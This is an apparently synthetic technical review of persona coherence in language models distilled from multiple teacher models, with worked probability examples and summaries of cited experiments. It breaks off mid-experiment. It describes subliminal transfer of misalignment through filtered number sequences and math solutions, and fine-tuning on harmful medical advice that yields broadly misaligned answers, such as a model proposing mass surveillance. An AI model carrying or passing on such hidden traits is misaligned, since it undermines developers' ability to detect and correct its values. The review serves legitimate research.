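# Persona coherence in language models trained on data from many teacher models

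## What it means to learn a character from several teachers

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Further training, known as post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, names its maker when a user asks, and declines certain requests. Post-training needs a large supply of example responses. People used to write them, but according to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training, text from strong models is now better than what most human writers produce at scale. Training one model on another's outputs or token probabilities is called distillation. The model being trained is the *student*, and the other is the *teacher*.

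Some student models have more than a dozen teachers, which come from different companies and behave differently. For example, one teacher writes long answers full of bullet points while another writes two plain sentences, and some decline a question about picking locks that others answer in full. It is unclear what character a student of all of them should end up with, and hardly anyone has measured it directly. Most experiments use one teacher at a time or track a trait as simple as a favourite animal, so most claims about learning a whole character from several teachers are inferences from narrower results.

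### Two routes from teacher to student

*Pooled fine-tuning* is ordinary supervised training on responses from several teachers, combined into one dataset. The developer gathers prompts, sends each to one or more teachers, discards responses that fail automatic checks, and shuffles the rest. Training then adjusts the student's parameters θ to maximise the average of log p_θ(y | x), where x is a prompt and y is a teacher's response to it. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) states the objective in this form. The objective has no term for which teacher wrote y, so if teacher A refused a prompt and teacher B answered it, the student gets two contradictory targets. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes this kind of training as distillation from a "cohort of LLM teachers" to one student.

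In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the response and a teacher scores each token. The developer runs the teacher over the student's text to get the probability the teacher would have given each token the student picked. In the version Lambert derives, the score is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. Suppose the student opens a reply with "Sorry", which it gave a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1, and training makes that opening more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the method is attractive because a student in use has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and a teacher's fixed answer doesn't show it how.

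In on-policy distillation with several teachers, each prompt has weights that set how much each teacher's scores count. A natural rule is to set them by subject, so that a mathematics specialist scores mathematics and a coding specialist scores code. The topic then works as a *source cue*, a feature of the prompt that predicts which teacher handled it. Token-by-token scoring also requires teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which is partly why, as Lambert notes, the method does well within a laboratory's own model family. Pooled fine-tuning can use text from any model. When teachers disagree, fine-tuning pushes the student to cover everything the teachers might write, while on-policy distillation lets it settle on one response to which a teacher assigns high probability.

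### Why developers use several teachers

Developers use models as teachers because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement (a person's choice between two responses) costs $1 to $10 or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. Developers use several teachers mainly to cover more skills, because the best available model for proofs may not be the best for conversation or code. Large laboratories also use several teachers to divide labour. Separate groups each train a specialist, and the laboratory distils the specialists into one final model. Lambert gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples.

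The strongest teacher does not always produce the strongest student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on answers to identical prompts, with one teacher per student. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, a test of how well a model uses material in its prompt. The student of Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher with a score of 27.0, scored lowest. A developer who cannot tell in advance which teacher will suit a student therefore has some reason to use several.

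Training on one model's text tends to reduce the variety of a student's writing. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether mixing sources prevents this. They fine-tuned Llama models on a question set with answers from Llama alone, from four models (Llama among them), or from people. They measured how predictable each student's writing was to the original Llama, using perplexity (lower means more predictable). For the 8-billion-parameter student, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after four, and 2.68 after human answers. Mixing sources prevented the narrowing, but the student's writing remained far more predictable than after training on human answers. Because the single source was Llama itself, the benefit of mixing may come from having several teachers or simply from having a teacher other than the student.

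*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), on a model for telecommunications engineering, makes the related argument that performance suffers when a student learns from a single teacher, because it picks up a narrow style of explanation. Right after fine-tuning, the mixed-teacher student scored lower than the single-teacher student on two telecommunications tests (68.0 against 72.0 and 42.0 against 59.0). After 100 steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it scored higher on both (75.0 against 65.2 and 75.0 against 72.9). The developers credit teacher diversity, but their mixture also matched teachers to kinds of task, which may account for some of the gain.

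How far the practice goes is visible in the documentation of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open 30-billion-parameter model that came out in August 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists the generating models for most of its post-training datasets:

- GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote about 1.29 million chat examples, with another model picking the best of four attempts.
- Versions of DeepSeek wrote several million mathematics solutions and proofs.
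- Google's gemma-3-4b-it, an earlier Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced one safety dataset of 44,091 examples.
- Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models produced 25,992 examples of what NVIDIA labels identity data, from hand-written prompts.

### The four parts of a persona

A model's *persona* is its recognisable pattern of style, self-description, values and refusals. The Nemotron list is a good reason to measure these separately, since the chat examples, identity data and safety data came from different teachers.

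Style covers length, layout, vocabulary and manner of reasoning, and simple counts can measure much of it. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the median length of a student's reasoning was close to its teacher's. When asked to play a grumpy neighbour called Mervin, one student began by restating what the user had said, while a student of a different teacher began with "We need answer as Mervin" and reasoned for more than twice as long.

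*Self-identification* is the student's answer when asked which model it is or who developed it. It is the easiest part to test, and released models sometimes wrongly name another company's product.

Values are harder to measure because no single number captures what a model favours when it has to choose. Researchers use stereotype tests, opinion questions, and the model's own judgments of which of two answers is better. NVIDIA found that some teachers' outputs occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives or aligned with particular political entities, and it removed the examples that its keyword and pattern filters caught. Such filters match wording, so they would miss a slant expressed without the phrases they look for.

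Researchers usually measure refusals by the share of harmful or borderline prompts a model declines, though a graded score gives more information. Schaffelder and Gatt, for instance, had a second model rate how harmful each response was.

Even with one teacher, the parts of a character can change separately, so a student that sounds like its teacher may not resemble it in other ways. Shimabucoro and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on one another's answers to neutral prompts. The students' judgments of which answer was better shifted towards the teacher's, but some students improved on tests of social bias even though their teacher scored worse than they did.

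### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer pools responses from two teachers. For requests about getting past locks, 70 per cent of the responses come from teacher A and 30 per cent from teacher B. A user writes: "I'm locked out of my house. How do I pick the front-door lock?" Teacher A always refuses and suggests a locksmith, while teacher B always gives instructions.

The student may acquire a *blended persona*, in which its responses fall between the teachers' in the same way on every prompt. It may instead acquire a *context-dependent persona* and behave like different teachers on different kinds of prompt. This requires a source cue, such as teacher A having answered the prompts that sounded like security questions and teacher B the ones that sounded like home repair. In *response-to-response switching*, the student behaves like different teachers across repeated samples from the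 same prompt. A student with a *majority-dominated persona* behaves like the teacher that supplied the most data, and does so more often than that teacher's share of the data would predict. For example, if the only teacher that refuses a request supplied 70% of the data, the student refuses it nearly every time instead of seven times in ten.

The table shows the expected pattern for ten samples of the locked-out user's request and for one sample of each of ten related requests. Seven of the related requests use security terms and three use home repair terms.

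| Outcome | Same request, ten samples | Ten related requests, one sample each |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Ten partial answers: how such locks work, a caution, the advice to call a locksmith | Ten partial answers of the same kind |
| Context-dependent | Ten full answers, because the request sounds like home repair | Seven refusals and three full answers, split by wording |
| Response-to-response switching | About seven refusals and three full answers | About seven refusals and three full answers, with no pattern in which |
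| Majority-dominated | Nine or ten refusals | Nine or ten refusals, whatever the wording |

Refusal counts alone can mislead. The context-dependent student and the switching student both refuse about seven of the related requests, and it takes a second run to show that the context-dependent student refuses the same seven again while the switching student refuses a different set. If the original request had sounded like a security question, the context-dependent student would have refused it all ten times and looked majority-dominated. A scorer that records only "refused" or "answered" will miss blending. Turning off random sampling, so that the student always takes its most likely token, can make switching look like majority rule. Ten samples are also too few to rule out chance, since a student that merely reproduces the mix by refusing 70 per cent of the time will still refuse nine or ten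 times in about 15 per cent of ten-sample trials.

A student can show different outcomes for different traits. For example, it could blend its teachers' styles, switch between their refusal behaviors and always name the same maker. It could also resemble none of them, because it had habits of its own before this training began. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that a student's starting model influenced its preferences more than the teacher's data did. Studies therefore need a *human-data control* as a baseline, which is the same starting model trained on human-written answers to the same prompts.

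### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may also acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait, which is called *subliminal learning*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported the original finding in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They discarded sequences that broke the format, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. Before training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time; afterwards, it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction produced no comparable shift.

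Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes it misbehave broadly, then trained students on number sequences it generated. Those students gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, against under 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, screened for any sign of misalignment, gave such answers about 8 per cent of the time.

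This transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, or to start from models that behave very similarly. The trait did not reliably pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said began from the same initialisation. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the simplest case. If a teacher takes one small training step from a shared starting point, a student that then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, will almost always improve on the objective the teacher's step served. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the full network.

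When a student has several teachers, the chance of hidden transfer probably depends on how closely they are related to the student. In a pool of text from unrelated model families, hidden transfer should be rare, unless earlier imitation has already brought the models close, a possibility Cloud and colleagues raise. For on-policy distillation, Song and Zheng describe a method in which the developer trains all the specialist teachers from one shared fine-tuned model. If the student also starts from that model, all its teachers meet the condition for hidden transfer. These predictions extrapolate from experiments with one teacher per student, and Cloud and colleagues leave open which complex traits can pass this way at all.

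## What theory predicts when teachers disagree

If a student model had unlimited data and could fit any distribution, the training objective alone would determine how it behaved after fine-tuning on pooled data from several teachers. It would behave like one teacher at a time, picking among them in proportion to the data each supplied. Real networks have limited data and capacity, and they have already learned characters in pre-training. Two accounts of how networks acquire traits therefore lead to predictions that depart from this ideal, one favouring a single whole persona and the other a blend. Almost all the evidence for both accounts comes from training on one source at a time, so we can only infer how they apply to several teachers.

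### The student copies the mixture

Let w_i(x) be teacher i's share of the responses to prompts like x, and let p_i(y | x) be the probability that teacher i answers x with response y. A response picked at random from the pool then has the distribution

p_mix(y | x) = Σ_i w_i(x) · p_i(y | x)

Fine-tuning maximises the average of log p_θ(y | x) over the pool. The gap between the best possible average and the student's average is a quantity called the KL divergence:

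KL(p_mix ‖ p_θ) = Σ_y p_mix(y | x) · log [p_mix(y | x) / p_θ(y | x)]

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best student is the one whose distribution equals p_mix. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *Transcendence* for experts with equal shares, and unequal shares change only the weights in p_mix. The derivation assumes infinite data, no limit on what the network can represent, and experts who all face the same inputs.

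The same reasoning applies to pre-training, where the "teachers" are millions of human writers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pre-trained model as a mixture over the unlabelled states of those writers, such as their moods, beliefs and goals.

The formula weights each teacher by its share of the responses to a given kind of prompt, not its share of the whole dataset. A teacher that wrote 5 per cent of the data but answered every medical question has a weight of 1 on medical questions. The ideal student's persona therefore depends on context when prompts contain a cue to which teacher answered them, a prediction that later experiments test directly. Without such a cue, the student switches personas from response to response.

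Suppose three teachers answered prompts like the locked-out user's question about picking a lock. Teacher A supplied 60 per cent of the responses and refuses nine times in ten. Teacher B supplied 25 per cent and refuses one time in five, and teacher C supplied 15 per cent and refuses one time in ten. The ideal student refuses with probability

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.605

No teacher refuses at a rate close to 60.5 per cent. But that is the rate across many samples, and each sample is an ordinary refusal or answer that one of the teachers could have given.

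### An opening commits the rest of the response

A language model writes one token at a time, so the mixture has to show up in its next-token probabilities. Applying the rules of conditional probability to p_mix gives

p_mix(next token | x, text so far) = Σ_i w_i(x, text so far) · p_i(next token | x, text so far)

where the new weight w_i(x, text so far) is proportional to w_i(x) · p_i(text so far | x). This is Bayes' rule, with the text so far as evidence about which teacher is "speaking". An opening typical of teacher A raises A's weight, and A's way of continuing becomes more likely.

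In the example, a refusal opening raises A from 0.60 to about 0.89 (0.54 / 0.605). An opening that starts to give instructions lowers A to 0.15.

| Teacher | Share of the data | Refusal rate | Weight after a refusal opening | Weight after an answering opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Further evidence sharpens the weights. If A would write the next sentence in 80 per cent of its refusals and the others would write it in only 30 per cent of theirs, A's weight rises from 0.89 to about 0.96. After an answering opening, B and C remain close until some mark of style separates them. Either way, the student grows more consistent as the response lengthens. The ideal student is therefore coherent within a response but not across responses, so a user who reads only one reply cannot notice the inconsistency.

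This requires the student to learn the features that distinguish the teachers' writing. A student that learned the overall refusal rate but didn't use the opening to infer which teacher wrote it would continue as A with probability 0.60. It might refuse in A's style and then give B's chatty list of lock-picking tools. Limited data or a small network makes this failure more likely, presumably most of all when the teachers have similar styles.

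### How sampling settings turn a mixture into majority rule

Everything so far assumes that the developer samples from the student's own probabilities, but many applications sharpen them first. Greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling, turns a 60.5 per cent chance of refusing into a certainty if every refusal opens with "Sorry" and no other response does. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how sharp the sampling is, has a smaller effect. The student refuses 60.5 per cent of the time at temperature 1, about 70 per cent at 0.5, and about 89 per cent at 0.2.

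Greedy decoding picks the most common opening word, which may not belong to the most common decision. Suppose the 60.5 per cent of responses that are refusals open with "Sorry" (25 per cent), "I" (20 per cent) or "Unfortunately" (15.5 per cent), while every answer opens with "First" (39.5 per cent). The student will answer every time. A developer who standardised the wording of answers but not refusals could cause this unintentionally.

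Zhang and colleagues prove the link between low temperature and majority voting, and they tested it on games from a very large number of human chess players rather than on data from teacher models. They trained small transformers on games by players rated below a ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. A model with a ceiling of 1500 gained no such advantage, which the researchers connect to less variety in its data.

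Voting helps in chess because weak players blunder in different ways, and the blunders cancel out. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and distinguish it from other ways a model can outperform its sources. There is no reason to expect the same benefit for character, because teachers' refusal policies differ systematically. A vote among them returns the policy behind the most common opening of a response.

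### Why on-policy distillation averages differently

In on-policy distillation, the token score (the teacher's log-probability minus the student's) has an expected value of −KL(p_θ ‖ p_i). The student's distribution is the first argument of this divergence but the second in pooled fine-tuning, so the two methods train the student toward different averages of the teachers.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, state the difference as a lemma. Take two equally weighted teachers that give every token some probability, and fix the text so far. Minimising KL(student ‖ A) + KL(student ‖ B) yields the normalised geometric mean: multiply the two probabilities for each token, take the square root, and rescale so that the results sum to one. Minimising KL(A ‖ student) + KL(B ‖ student) yields the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. Narang and colleagues study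 these divergences as penalties added to fine-tuning and leave the fine-tuning term itself out of the lemma. The algebra extends directly to unequal weights, where the geometric mean becomes

p_geo(y | x) ∝ Π_i p_i(y | x)^w_i

For a two-way choice such as refusing or answering, this means averaging the teachers' log-odds (the log of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering). The three teachers' log-odds are 2.20, −1.39 and −2.20. Their weighted average is 0.64, which corresponds to a refusal rate of about 65.5 per cent.

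A gap of five percentage points would be hard to detect in practice. The two averages differ more when one teacher almost never shows a behaviour. If C's refusal rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the arithmetic mean falls only from 60.5 to 59.0 per cent, but the geometric mean falls from 65.5 to 48.4 per cent. A teacher with 15 per cent of the weight can thus nearly block behaviour to which it assigns a very low probability.

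A teacher cannot block a behaviour that its own training left unchanged. Narang and colleagues consider a token that one teacher makes more likely than it was in the starting model, while the other teacher leaves its probability unchanged. If the first teacher doubles the token's probability, the arithmetic mean is 1.5 times the starting probability and the geometric mean is at least 1.41 times. An oddity that a single teacher introduced therefore survives in weaker form under both kinds of training.

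For persona, the larger difference is that the geometric mean favours compromise responses. Suppose two teachers have equal weight. One refuses 80 per cent of the time, gives a partial answer 19 per cent of the time and a full answer 1 per cent of the time. For the other, the refusal and full-answer rates are swapped. The mixture gives about 40 per cent refusals, 40 per cent full answers and 19 per cent partial answers. Under the geometric mean, partial answers rise to 52 per cent, because refusals and full answers each have a probability of only 1 per cent under one of the teachers. The exponents also stay fixed throughout the response, with A's at 0.60, so the student has no hidden "speaker" to identify.

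On-policy distillation should therefore produce something closer to a blended persona when every teacher scores the same prompts. But if each subject has its own specialist teacher, the student has nothing to average. The student also has to write a compromise before a teacher can reward it, so a student that starts out either refusing flatly or answering in full may settle on one of those instead.

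### Picking out a character from pre-training

The mixture result does not account for what the network had already learned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, starts with that earlier learning. In its account, pre-training on stories, forums and interviews teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training mostly determines which of them plays the "Assistant", the character whose lines the model writes in a chat.

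In the persona selection model, pre-training leaves the network with a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example, an input x with an output y, then counts as evidence, raising the weight of hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y and lowering the weight of the others. The result is a revised distribution over Assistants, and chance and context still affect which one appears in a given conversation. *R²A* (2026) writes this as an integral over personas of the probability of each persona in the current context times the probability of the behaviour given that persona. The expression has the same form as p_mix, with characters from pre-training in place of teachers.

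A student model might treat each training example as the work of a new speaker, or treat all of them as the work of one character. These two views predict nearly the same outcome when there is a single teacher, but they can differ greatly when there are several. The mixture result corresponds to a new speaker each time. If the student instead looks for one Assistant who could have written all the data, evidence accumulates across examples and the student can settle on a single candidate.

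The worked example shows how quickly. Let the student weigh up candidates that resemble A, B and C. Refusals make up 60.5 per cent of the pool, and each one favours the A-like candidate over the B-like one by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Each answer favours the B-like candidate by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The average change in the log-odds is

0.605 × ln 4.5 − 0.395 × ln 8 ≈ 0.089

per example in A's favour. That is a slight lean, but it accumulates: after 100 examples the odds have shifted towards A by a factor of about 7,000. The C-like candidate loses faster still. The student ends up refusing 90 per cent of the time from a pool with 60.5 per cent refusals, which is a majority-dominated persona produced by training and not by the sampling settings.

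The candidate most like the largest teacher is not always selected. If A's refusal rate rises to 99 per cent and nothing else changes, each answer in the pool counts against the A-like candidate by a factor of 80. The B-like candidate then overtakes it, even though 66 per cent of the pool is refusals. This kind of selection favours the character that best accounts for all the teachers' data, which puts a rigid character at a disadvantage because it accounts badly for exceptions.

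Marks and colleagues do not work through such a case, and they explicitly decline to claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. The calculation is also complicated by a fourth candidate, an assistant that refuses about 60 per cent of the time, which would fit the pool better than any of the other three. Whether one persona takes over probably depends on whether pre-training supplied a believable character that inconsistent, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes models that had to play people with conflicting views, such as a social liberal who supports military spending. The models often played a single consistent type instead. The paper suggests two causes, a training objective that penalised contradiction and data full of ideologically consistent archetypes. It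 studies simulated survey respondents, not students of several teachers, so it is only an analogy.

Contradictory training could also make a single response contradict itself. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. They guess that the network held contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, as both helpful and inclined to say "No" to simple arithmetic questions, and failed to combine them. A student trained on teachers that disagree may face such contradictions on a far larger scale. The ideal mixture would not fail this way, because its mixture weights settle as the response goes on.

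The evidence for persona selection comes mostly from narrow training on one kind of data. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the United States 38 states. They also cite work on GPT-4o in which an internal feature mediated bad behaviour after fine-tuning. That feature had already responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Both results support the idea that training moves a network towards an existing character, but neither involves two characters competing in the same dataset. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour persona selection explains. They also discuss a "router" view, on which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to show. A student with a router could keep several teachers'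 characters and pick between them by topic.

### Adding directions in activation space

Another account treats a trait as something that varies in degree, rather than as part of a whole character. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait. Adding that direction to the activations, a method called steering, makes the model show more of the trait.

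Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, use this to explain how a love of cats can pass from teacher to student through number sequences. Their teacher was a small open model (Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct or Gemma-3-4b-it) instructed to love cats or show some other trait. They measured the average shift the instruction caused in the teacher's activations and called it the teacher's vector. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered number sequences and measured how its activations had shifted. Over training, the student's shift became increasingly aligned with the teacher's vector, while the similarity stayed near 0.1 for a student of an uninstructed teacher.

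The researchers also intervened on the vectors to test whether they caused the behaviour. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the instruction still in place, eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Adding the student's learned vector to an untrained copy reproduced much of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half, but not all, of its trait-related behaviour.

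The account covers a narrow range of cases. Each student in these experiments had only one teacher, and the preference transferred only under low-rank adaptation with an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately. Full fine-tuning did not raise the preference in any of the three models tested. Directions from one model were little or no help in predicting another model's output, which fits the earlier finding that subliminal learning needs a shared starting model.

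Extending this to several teachers is inference, but the first step is simple. The gradient on a pooled dataset is the weighted average of the gradients on each teacher's part. If each part pushes the student along that teacher's vector v_i, then early in training the student should move roughly along

v_student ≈ Σ_i w_i · v_i

A student trained on a cheerful teacher and a terse one would carry some of both vectors on every prompt, which looks like a blended persona. The approximation applies only to teachers that are altered copies of the student's starting model, and an optimiser that rescales gradients will distort the weights somewhat.

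Summed vectors may not produce blended behaviour, and researchers who add them by hand report mixed results. *PERSONA* (2026) handles a character under deadline pressure by adding a dependability vector and subtracting equal or smaller amounts of compassion and sociability, and reports a more authentic reply. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that simply adding several personality vectors often degrades the output, because each one distorts the space in which the next one acts. The angle between vectors seems to matter. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one report that addition succeeds when vectors are nearly at right angles, and another that the directions for the Big Five personality traits are not independent.

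The fullest count comes from *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which added steering vectors for every pair of 19 traits in one open-weight model. Of the 171 pairs, 64 combined constructively, 67 ended with one trait dominating, and 40 interfered destructively. All 40 destructive pairs joined two traits that were easy to steer. When one trait was already natural to the model, the pair either combined constructively or the natural trait suppressed the other. For a student of several teachers, this suggests that a trait shared with the starting model may persist more strongly than its share of the data would predict. However, these vectors were at maximum strength, and a student trained on pooled data would presumably have weaker ones.

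Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a reason to doubt that intermediate vectors mean intermediate characters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as statements typical of a psychopath. They varied both the number of persona-matching examples in the prompt, N, and the strength of a steering vector, m. The log-odds of a persona-matching answer followed

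log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Predictions from this formula correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data. Bigelow and colleagues read the vector as changing the model's prior belief that it is playing the persona, and the examples as evidence for it. On that reading, half a vector makes the full persona appear more often, and the student switches between characters where the activations suggested a blend.

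The formula also gives the geometric mean described above if log-odds rise linearly with the vector, because a weighted sum of the teachers' vectors then gives a weighted average of their log-odds. In the worked example, this mean is 65.5 per cent.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Refusal rates on the training prompts are a poor test of these accounts. If a student refuses 90 per cent of the time when the pool refuses 60.5 per cent, its training loss is about 0.30 higher per response than if it matched the pool, and enough training will push it back towards the pool's rate regardless of what is happening inside the model. The accounts' predictions differ on new prompts, where the loss has not corrected the student, and they differ most clearly about how traits go together.

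Suppose teacher A ends 80 per cent of its responses with a follow-up question, and B and C end 10 per cent of theirs that way, whether they have just refused or answered. A researcher samples one new lock-picking prompt many times at temperature 1. The prompt stays the same, so no source cue can vary. If the teachers would keep their old refusal rates on it, the simplest version of each account gives these figures:

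| Account | Refusals | Follow-up question after a refusal | Follow-up question after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of teachers | 60.5% | 72% | 21% |
| One selected persona, resembling A | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Summed directions, each trait separate | 65.5% | 49% | 49% |

The last two columns best distinguish the predictions. In a mixture, refusing and asking a follow-up question occur together because both are more common in A's responses. A student with one selected persona asks at A's rate whether or not it refuses. A student with separately summed traits asks at an intermediate rate, with no link between asking and refusing.

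If Bigelow and colleagues are right that a direction raises the odds of a whole persona, a student with summed directions would also show linked habits, and the table could not distinguish it from a mixture. Their yes-or-no questions cannot show whether they are right, because a 50 per cent "yes" rate fits both a mild character and an extreme one that appears half the time. A researcher could add a teacher's vector to the starting model at a series of strengths and have judges grade long responses on a scale. If the scores moved gradually from one end to the other as the strength increased, that would mean that directions blend, whereas if they stayed clustered at the two ends and only the proportions changed, that would mean that the student switches between personas.

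## Experiments that pool sources with opposed behaviour

To test whether a student reproduces the mixture of its sources, a researcher needs the rate of a disputed behaviour in each source alone, the rate in the pooled student, and sources that answered the same prompts, so that nothing in a prompt signals which source it came from. Narang and colleagues come closest to supplying all three. Their pooled students learned from several datasets, but the datasets differ in a single fault, such as harmful medical advice. The other experiments in this section are just as narrow, tracking favourite colours, harmfulness scores or a judge's preferences among summaries. None of these experiments measured a whole persona, so any conclusion about one is an extrapolation.

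### Harmful and sound medical advice in one pool

Narang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two sets of answers to the same 7,049 medical questions, one giving harmful advice and the other sound advice. They added the same 1,122 examples of a useful skill, working out the intent behind a short user request, to both sets.

The researchers first trained six single-source models, three on the harmful set and three on the sound set. Within each group, the models differed only in random seed. They then formed panels of four models with harmful-to-sound ratios of 1:3, 2:2 and 3:1. For each panel, they trained one pooled student on data mixed in the same ratio. Every model answered each of 16 medical questions five times, and another language model judged which of the 80 answers contained harmful advice.

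The three models trained on harmful advice gave harmful answers 39, 46 and 44 times out of 80. The three trained on sound advice gave 3, 5 and 2 harmful answers, and the starting model gave one. The table compares the average of the four single-source models in each panel with the pooled student. Its last column covers a model with averaged weights, discussed below.

| Harmful : sound | Average of single-source models | Pooled student (95% interval) | Averaged weights (95% interval) |
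|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 15.3% | 21.25% (8.75 to 36.25) | 6.25% (0 to 13.75) |
| 2:2 | 29.1% | 23.75% (16.25 to 31.25) | 23.75% (7.5 to 42.5) |
| 3:1 | 41.25% | 42.5% (28.75 to 57.5) | 36.25% (22.5 to 51.25) |

The pooled student's rate is compatible with the mixture prediction at all three ratios, but the intervals are wide enough to fit many other predictions too. The data can partly test majority rule. A student that simply adopted the behaviour of the larger group would give harmful answers about 4 per cent of the time at 1:3 and 54 per cent at 3:1, and only the 1:3 figure falls outside the interval. The evidence against majority rule therefore comes from one student, which gave 17 harmful answers when three quarters of its medical data was sound. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test questions. Narang and colleagues trained one pooled student per ratio, and a second training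 run might have given a different result, as the spread from 39 to 46 among the harmful-advice models suggests.

Pooling diluted the behaviour the sources disagreed on but not their shared skill at identifying intent. The starting model identified the right intent 66 per cent of the time, the single-source models 85 to 87 per cent, and the pooled students 85 to 86 per cent.

An average rate cannot show whether the student switches between good and bad advice on the same question or gives good advice on some questions and bad advice on others. The intervals help distinguish the two, because the researchers computed them by resampling whole questions, which makes an interval wider when harmful answers cluster on a few questions. At 2:2, the pooled student and the averaged-weights model each gave 19 harmful answers, but the averaged model's interval is more than twice as wide. Its harmful answers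 must have come from a few questions that it got wrong most of the time, while the pooled student got many questions wrong some of the time. The pooled student's interval is about as narrow as it would be if every question carried the same 24 per cent risk, which is what switching from response to response would produce. A blended persona could also produce this pattern if the student always gave mildly bad advice and the judge only sometimes counted it as harmful. At 1:3 and 3:1, the pooled student's harmful answers clustered more, perhaps because some questions invite bad advice more than others.

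### Averaging weights instead of data

Narang and colleagues built the averaged-weights model without training it on pooled data. They averaged the weight changes from training each single-source model in the panel and added the result to the starting model. This is a more literal version of adding directions inside a network, which would average the four models' log-odds of a harmful answer rather than their rates. Averaging the log-odds calculated from the single-source counts gives about 8, 19 and 33 per cent for the three panels. The averaged-weights model's actual rates of 6.25, 23.75 and 36.25 per cent are closer to these figures than to the plain averages of the rates.

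The pooled student is closer to the plain averages at two of the three ratios, which would fit the theory that pooled data follow the arithmetic mean and summed changes follow the geometric one. However, only the 1:3 panel separates the two predictions, and the margins there are small. The pooled student's interval starts at 8.75 per cent, slightly above the 8 per cent that log-odds averaging predicts, and the averaged model's interval ends at 13.75 per cent, slightly below the plain average of 15.3 per cent. The single-source rates are also uncertain because each comes from 80 answers.

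The effects of bad medical training also spread to other subjects. When the researchers asked one harmful-advice model what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed constant surveillance and a ban on independent thought. The pooled and averaged models gave between 12 and 34 misaligned answers in 320 responses to a broader set of prompts, depending on the ratio and the method. These answers are the closest the study comes to measuring values, and they show that a fault in one subject can affect a pooled student's answers in others even when its sources conflict on that fault.

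### A pool with five harmful parts and one sound part

In a separate experiment, Narang and colleagues split a harmful medical dataset into five parts, added one sound part of equal size, and trained a student on all six. The student gave harmful medical answers only 28 times in 320, or 8.75 per cent, so the sound sixth of the data seems at first to have had more influence than the harmful five sixths.

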